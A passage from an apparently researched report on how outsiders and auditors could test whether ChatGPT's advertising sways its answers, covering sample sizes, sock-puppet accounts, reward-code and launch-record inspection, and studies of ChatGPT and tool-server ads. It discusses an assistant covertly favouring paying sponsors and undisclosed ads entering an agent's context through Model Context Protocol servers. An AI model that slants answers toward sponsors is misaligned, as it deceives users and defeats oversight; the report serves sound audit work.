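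n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a rise from 50 to 52 percent, the bracket is 0.4996 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 9,800. A rise to 55 percent takes only about 1,600 answers per arm, while a rise to 50.5 percent takes about 157,000.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but an assistant often repeats its recommendation when it gets the same question again. If the two answers in a pair differ only 10 percent of the time, the auditor can detect the same 2-point rise with about 2,000 pairs.

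In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), Żatuchin uses simulations based on data from five earlier studies to examine how often auditors need to repeat a question about brands. Those studies covered subjects such as gender bias and differences between languages, not sponsorship. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells brand-tracking tools based on the method.

The practical difficulty is changing the sponsor. Researchers could do this in the flight-booking experiments because they wrote the system prompts. Nobody outside OpenAI can edit the payment records behind ChatGPT, but outsiders can buy ads. A university could recruit 200 similar small hotels, randomly choose half to advertise on ChatGPT for three months, and track how often ChatGPT recommends each one. If a hotel's share of recommendations normally changes by about 5 percentage points in three months (one standard deviation), the experiment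 would detect an average effect of about 2 points.

A positive result would not prove that OpenAI sells influence, because ChatGPT might be responding to reviews from guests the ads brought in. A negative result would rule out a large average effect of buying ads. It would not rule out an effect of commissions or private partnerships, which a university can't buy.

### What paired tests miss

Personalization is the first gap, because an assistant may answer a new test account differently from an account someone has used for a year. In the flight experiments, models favored sponsors more when users seemed rich. Auditors can imitate different users with simulated accounts, known as sock puppets. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has a language model act as a person with a given age, race, education level, US city and political type.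 An audit of commercial bias would also need to simulate income and past purchases. Even then, the accounts would lack the private details that people reveal over months of conversation.

Bias on rare topics can be hard to detect in an average across all topics. Suppose payment raises a sponsor's share from 50 to 70 percent, but only on 1 percent of topics. An auditor who knows which topics to test needs about 90 answers per arm. Across all topics, the average rise is 0.2 percentage points, which takes about 980,000 answers per arm to detect. An auditor who tests 20 topics separately must set a stricter standard for each, or one of them will probably show an effect by chance.

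Outsiders can detect slow drift more easily than they can explain it. If an assistant favors a group of hotel companies by half a percentage point more each month, comparing each month with the one before will usually miss the change. After a year the change totals 6 points, which can be detected by comparing about 1,100 answers from the first month with as many from the last. But hotels open, close and renovate during a year, so the change alone does not show that money caused it.

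*ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, an analysis by the marketing firm Seer Interactive, reports that the visibility of its clients' brands in ChatGPT's answers had been shifting since 1 December 2025, before OpenAI announced ads in January. The firm calls this "a smoking gun". But developers change their models often and for many reasons, so outsiders can't tell from a before-and-after comparison whether advertising caused the shift.

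A successful test can also become outdated quickly. Battelle notes in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) that OpenAI promised independent answers while reserving the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models". Auditors would have to repeat their tests after major changes to either the ads or the model.

### What an auditor could inspect

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that users can't tell whether a company has subtly adjusted answers to favor a product without access to its training data or fine-tuning processes. That is too strong for large effects, which paired tests can detect without such access, but those tests can't identify the cause. To find out why an assistant favors Birch, an auditor would need three kinds of records.

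Someone reading the code that calculates the reward would find an explicit commission term within hours but would not find a faulty proxy, because the code may just call a reward model whose preferences come from its training data.

The training data would show whether that reward model learned from clicks, bookings or conversations that began with an ad. An auditor can't read billions of examples, but can trace each dataset's source and search for records linked to advertisers. The auditor could also compare the reward model's scores for answers that differ only in whether they recommend a sponsor. A consistent gap would show that training favored sponsors, even if nobody intended it.

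Launch records would show which versions the company compared, what managers knew about each one, and which they chose. Suppose a company made 30 launches with ten candidates each. If income played no part and was unrelated to anything managers looked for, they would choose the top earner about three times, and the probability of their choosing it eight or more times would be less than 1 percent. That result should prompt questions, but users may also have preferred those versions, so an auditor would have to compare candidates that users rated equally.

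Records can be incomplete because a manager who knows which version earns the most can find another reason to choose it and write down only that reason. Interviews help, and so does a rule that the people choosing a version never see income figures. An auditor can use the company's access logs to check whether they followed that rule.

Inside access would also improve the paired tests. An auditor with a private copy of the live system could change every payment, including commissions, and rerun a sample of real requests with the users' histories attached. This would reduce the problems of personalization and rare topics, though the company would have to protect those users' privacy.

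### What studies of ChatGPT's ads have measured

The most detailed outside study so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups, used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

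Accounts that represented lower-income users were more likely to see ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2 percent for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that pattern holds across the whole income range, the odds for an account with $50,000 more income are about 36 percent as high. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain the income pattern. It might come from advertisers' targeting or from the conversations the accounts had, so it does not prove that OpenAI targets poorer people.

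In an October article for the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, three of the researchers discussed who sees the ads (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). Their study also found that the ads were clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers. That supports OpenAI's promise about layout, but not its promise about the answers.

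Commercial firms have mostly counted ads. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported in June that ads appeared in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses, with the lowest rate, 6.7 percent, for prompts about games. In September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported a rate of 47 percent for video gaming. The two gaming figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts responses and the second counts whole chats by US desktop users. The relevance of the ads also varies widely, and in niche categories such as relationships, more than half had no connection to the prompt, according to *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (MediaPost, 2026).

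None of these studies tests whether payment changes the answers. Seer Interactive came closest by tracking brands in the answers, but it had no comparison group. As recently as November, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, by Lurie and colleagues. No public controlled test has therefore confirmed or refuted OpenAI's central promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

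Counting labeled ads can also miss paid content. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, identified 1,346 ads and classified 751 of them, more than half, as undisclosed.

Assistants have a similar weak point when they use outside tools. Pouryousef and colleagues examined servers that give AI agents information through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Only 0.57 percent of the 101,363 open servers showed evidence of advertising. But of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected, 9.3 percent had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. The servers' operators placed most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify.

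Such an ad can enter an assistant's context even if the deployer sells no advertising and keeps all revenue data out of training. The researchers measured what the servers send but not what assistants then tell users. They propose attaching a standard label to each ad, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes. An outsider could check those labels without the deployer's help.

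### Which guarantees outsiders can check

| Guarantee | What outsiders can check | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Payment independence | Whether buying ads changes the answers to a chosen set of questions | Effects of private deals, on rare topics and on users with long histories |
| Floor | The quality of answers to sample questions, if the company publishes its standard | Average welfare across the requests that users really make |
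| Baseline | Whether answers are worse than a competitor's, which is weak evidence | A comparison with a twin trained without the revenue term |
| Training separation | Almost nothing | Reward code, training data and launch records |

Outsiders have seen companies' internal evidence mostly in exceptional cases. Reuters reviewed internal documents about Meta, the FTC quoted Amazon's executives in a lawsuit, and OpenAI explained its launch decision after users had already seen the result. A company that promises neutrality would need to allow regular outside inspection, because if it inspected itself alone, it would be judging its own conflict of interest.

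A regulator is the strongest candidate to check the company where the law lets it demand records, but it would need engineers who can read them. A private audit firm could hire those engineers more easily. But if the company chooses and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, so a regulator or an independent body should appoint it.

Academic researchers have less to lose from an unfavorable finding, but companies can restrict what they publish, as Pandora did with the study of its ads. An access agreement would have to let researchers publish without the company's approval, except for personal data and trade secrets. The researchers could then run the sponsor tests on a copy of the system, while an appointed auditor checked each release's reward code, training data and launch records.
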